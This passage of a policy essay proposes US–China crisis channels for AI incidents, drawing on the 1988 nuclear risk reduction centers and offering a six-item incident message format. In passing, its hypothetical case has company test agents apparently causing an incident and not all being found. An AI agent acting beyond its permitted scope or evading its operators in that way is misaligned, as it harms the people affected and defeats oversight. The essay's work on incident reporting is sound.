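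Institutional contacts would not depend on a single broker. A duty desk at CAISI with a counterpart in Beijing would keep working if a staff member resigned. Personal ties could still help the desks in their first months, before their staff know one another.

Fixed message formats have a precedent in the nuclear risk reduction centers that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1988, which exchanged routine notices about missile launches and inspections. These exchanges gave staff on both sides practice for handling an urgent message. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. An AI channel could begin with harmless messages, such as a monthly test or a notice that an institute had published a new safety evaluation.

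A first AI incident message might need only six items:

- whether the sender speaks for a government, a company or only themselves
- what happened, and whether it is still happening
- whether the sender believes it was an accident, an attack or something not yet known
- how confident the sender is, and on what evidence
- what the other side should do immediately
- when the next message will come

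In the hypothetical case, a useful official message could read: "Company test agents are probably responsible. We have not found them all. Block the attached addresses. We will write again in one hour." This message reveals nothing about how the model works, and stating the uncertainty protects the sender's credibility if the first explanation turns out to be wrong.

The two countries would have to write the format together. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, supports incident reporting and early warning but says China would not accept risk frameworks defined by the United States alone, according to aisafetychina. Experts from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue could write a first draft using their glossary, and engineers with ties in both countries could test it on hypothetical accidents. This would probably be the easiest safeguard to start with, because it requires no security clearances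 and exposes no secrets. To complete even this short form, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as an incident, which they left open in September's agreement.
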